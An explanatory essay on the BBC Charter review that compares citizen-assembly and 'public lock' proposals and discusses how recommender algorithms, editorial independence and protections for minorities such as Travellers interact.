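The BBC's Royal Charter, which sets out its purposes and how it is run, expires at the end of 2027. The government began its review in December 2025 with a Green Paper, a consultation document on possible changes. It received more than 110,000 responses, according to the British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*. The government had not published its decisions in a White Paper by 8 December 2026, when the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said it would do so before Christmas, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026).

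The Commons media committee published its recommendations in *BBC Royal Charter Review* on 1 October 2026 (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2026). They differ a good deal from what Edwards and Moss, as well as Demos, want.

| Proposal | Power for the public | AI and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Moss | Regular citizens' assemblies, whose results Ofcom uses | Nothing specific |
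| Demos | A standing panel that must get replies, and a "public lock" on fundamental changes | The panel defines the scope of the BBC's investment in AI for the public good, and the BBC reports on how it uses AI |
| Commons committee | Formal public engagement every ten years | A public purpose on innovation and technology, and prominence for trustworthy news on social media |

Edwards and Moss, who ran the 2020 online assembly, want the new assemblies to consider strategic, operational and governance decisions facing the BBC. Ofcom would use the results to set out what the public expects of the BBC, then judge it against those expectations. The agenda would be open, and organisers would use outreach and interviews to include people who don't come to assemblies.

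The proposal would give assemblies some influence, but it depends heavily on Ofcom. Edwards and Moss say that the BBC should answer to the public directly, not through a regulator or the government, yet Ofcom would decide what the assemblies' conclusions required. The word "operational" is also broad, and could mean how the BBC handles complaints or how its recommender ranked stories last week.

Demos proposes a permanent panel of 100 to 120 citizens, with stricter protection for editorial decisions. The panel would deal with a supervisory board on strategy and appointments. The director general's team would make the editorial decisions, and the board could not interfere. Demos accepts that the BBC already does a lot of audience research, including a 2025 survey with more than 870,000 responses. But it argues that the BBC frames the questions itself, and that the answers provide too little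 information about the trade-offs it has to make.

Demos also has the most to say about AI. It calls the design of the BBC's algorithms "a values choice" and says the BBC must make that choice openly. Its proposed AI report would cover how often the BBC uses AI, what goes wrong and what audiences complain about. The report would help any panel, since citizens can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Demos clearly gives the panel a role in deciding which AI projects deserve investment, but it makes the BBC accountable for deciding what a recommender should favour.

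The public lock would apply only to fundamental changes, such as abolishing the BBC, weakening its independence or rewriting its public purposes. According to Demos's entry in *The Alternative Green Paper*, such a change would have to go through these steps:

1. An assembly of about 150 people, chosen by lottery, deliberates for at least four weekends and publishes a report.
2. At least three years later, an assembly of entirely new members considers the same question.
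3. The House of Commons, the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly each have to approve the change by a two-thirds majority.

The delay should stop a government from dismantling the BBC in anger over one programme. But the public wouldn't quite have the final say, because both assemblies only advise. A change they opposed would go ahead if the four legislatures approved it. A few politicians could also block a change that both assemblies wanted. If all 90 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly voted, 31 of them would be enough. And since one Parliament can't bind the next, a later government could presumably try to repeal the lock with an ordinary majority, though it would have to do so in public.

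A lock would protect the BBC's purposes, from which its software's aims should come. It wouldn't prevent anyone from changing the software itself, which matters because no broadcaster could wait three years to adjust a recommender. Demos would put practical matters in a separate agreement that an independent commission would review every six to eight years, with input from the panel.

The Commons committee would make the Charter permanent and end political appointments to the BBC's board. Both changes would reduce ministers' leverage without giving the public much more influence. Demos' *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026) welcomes the recommendations but argues that the BBC still needs the panel and the lock. Campaigners at the Media Reform Coalition complain in *MPs’ proposals fail to match the scale of crises facing the BBC* that the public has been unable to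 help decide the next Charter, and that the committee spent most of its time hearing from media executives and current and former senior BBC figures.

The committee's recommendation that the BBC have a public purpose of combating misinformation and disinformation could reduce its editorial independence. Demos had warned in its evidence that if Ofcom regulated such a duty, editorial decisions would become questions of legal compliance. For example, a reporter might obtain an estimate of deaths in care homes that a minister dismisses as misinformation. If Ofcom had to assess how well the BBC countered false claims, it might have to decide whether the reporter or the minister was right. The BBC's engineers might also set its chatbot to avoid the estimate until someone had settled the dispute. A carefully written duty could limit Ofcom to checking whether the BBC has good methods for verifying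 facts, but that would still give the regulator a new reason to examine how the newsroom works.

Dan Hind and Tom Mills, also writing in *The Alternative Green Paper*, would go much further than Demos and turn the BBC into a co-operative with everyone in the UK as a member. A council of 120 members, chosen by lot and mostly serving one year, would hold managers to account, and changes to the Charter would need the informed consent of the co-operative's members. A permanent News and Current Affairs Panel would assess and help shape the BBC's work in that area. Hind and Mills intend this to protect the BBC from politicians, and short terms would make council members harder to capture. But a panel that helps shape the news would be much more closely involved in editorial decisions than one that discusses strategy.

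### Aims for the public, stories for the editors

A division of labour could avoid much of the conflict. The public would set lasting aims, and editors would apply them story by story. Citizens might spend a weekend discussing an aim and decide, for example, that everyone should hear about plans to close local services. An editor with perhaps ten minutes to choose would then decide whether that night's bulletin should open with planned care home closures or a factory fire.

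European Union law makes a similar distinction. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, forbids member states and their regulators from interfering in or trying to influence editorial policies and decisions. It also requires states to ensure that public service media are editorially independent and offer a plurality of information and opinions, in accordance with their remit. A state can therefore set a broadcaster's remit but not choose its stories. The Act doesn't bind the UK, but Demos wants the BBC's Charter to match the Act's guarantee of adequate funding.

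The Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over which programmes or publications to offer and how to organise them, which fairly describes what a recommender does. A law that let a regulator set the ranking weights could therefore break the Act, even if the weights came from a citizens' assembly. The Act would probably allow an assembly to advise a broadcaster if the broadcaster only had to reply.

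Software makes it harder to separate setting aims from choosing stories, because a single ranking rule affects thousands of stories in advance. Suppose citizens want less crime news because it makes people think their streets are more dangerous than they are. An editor who accepted this would drop some stories about routine burglaries but still lead with a police cover-up. A recommender that subtracted 0.2 from the score of every crime story would demote both, even months after the citizens had met.

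Editors therefore need the power to override the rule, and the broadcaster should record when and why they do. A panel could review the record twice a year. The arrangement would be working if editors had overridden the rule for a dozen major stories, but if they had done so every day, they would have replaced the public's aim with their own. The panel has to review these decisions afterwards, because approving each one in advance would amount to editing the news.

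### When the public wants less news about a minority

Suppose an assembly of 100 people votes by 68 to 32 for the BBC to show less news about Travellers, who face a lot of hostility in Britain. This is a general, lasting aim rather than a decision about a particular story, so the division of labour alone wouldn't rule it out.

Engineers could take an afternoon to demote every story that mentions Travellers by subtracting 0.2 from its score. If the last story on the front page scores 0.60, a report that a council has illegally evicted several families would fall from 0.72 to 0.52 and drop off the front page, even though no editor had rejected it.

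Some of the 68 may simply dislike Travellers. Others may have noticed that crime reports often identify a suspect as a Traveller when this is irrelevant to the crime, a complaint many Travellers would share. The BBC could address it by mentioning people's ethnicity only when it is relevant, as the code that most British newspapers follow already requires. This would reduce hostile coverage without changing the eviction story's position. Organisers should therefore ask an assembly for its reasons as well as its votes.

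The law offers only limited protection against the hostile version. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to publish it, and forbids discrimination in that freedom. A public authority that ordered a broadcaster to suppress news about one ethnic group would probably violate it. But nobody has a general right to news coverage. Britain's Equality Act, which bans discrimination by most service providers, largely exempts the content of broadcasts. The exemption stops people from suing over every programme they think unfair, but it may also make a slanted recommender legal.

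The remit therefore has to do much of the work. The BBC's duty to reflect the whole of the UK, for instance, is hard to square with hiding news about one of its communities. Before an assembly met, its rules could state that it may not:

- reduce coverage of people because of their ethnicity, religion or another protected characteristic
- ask for false reports or the suppression of true ones
- make demands about named people, political parties or current investigations
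- see or approve stories before publication

A rule can have the same effect without naming anyone. "Fewer stories about land disputes" might sound harmless but remove most of the news about Travellers. Engineers could check for this by running the proposed rule on the previous year's stories. If it made the average story 5 per cent less visible and stories about Travellers 40 per cent less visible, the assembly would need to know before it voted.

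Someone also has to decide when a proposal breaks the limits. Editors could reject every awkward recommendation as a threat to their independence, and ministers could use the limits to protect themselves. An independent appeal body would be a better choice, provided that it published its reasons and let the assembly reword its proposal. The 68 could still campaign to change the Charter itself, but with a public lock they would need to keep going for years and win over two-thirds of the members of four legislatures. Few of the other cases show the value of this delay so clearly.

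The limits should apply to the broadcaster's own staff too, because editorial independence protects an editor's choice to drop the eviction story as much as the choice to run it. A recommender could also learn to demote such stories because readers avoid clicking on them, even if no assembly, editor or engineer decided that it should. The check on last year's stories would be just as useful in that case.
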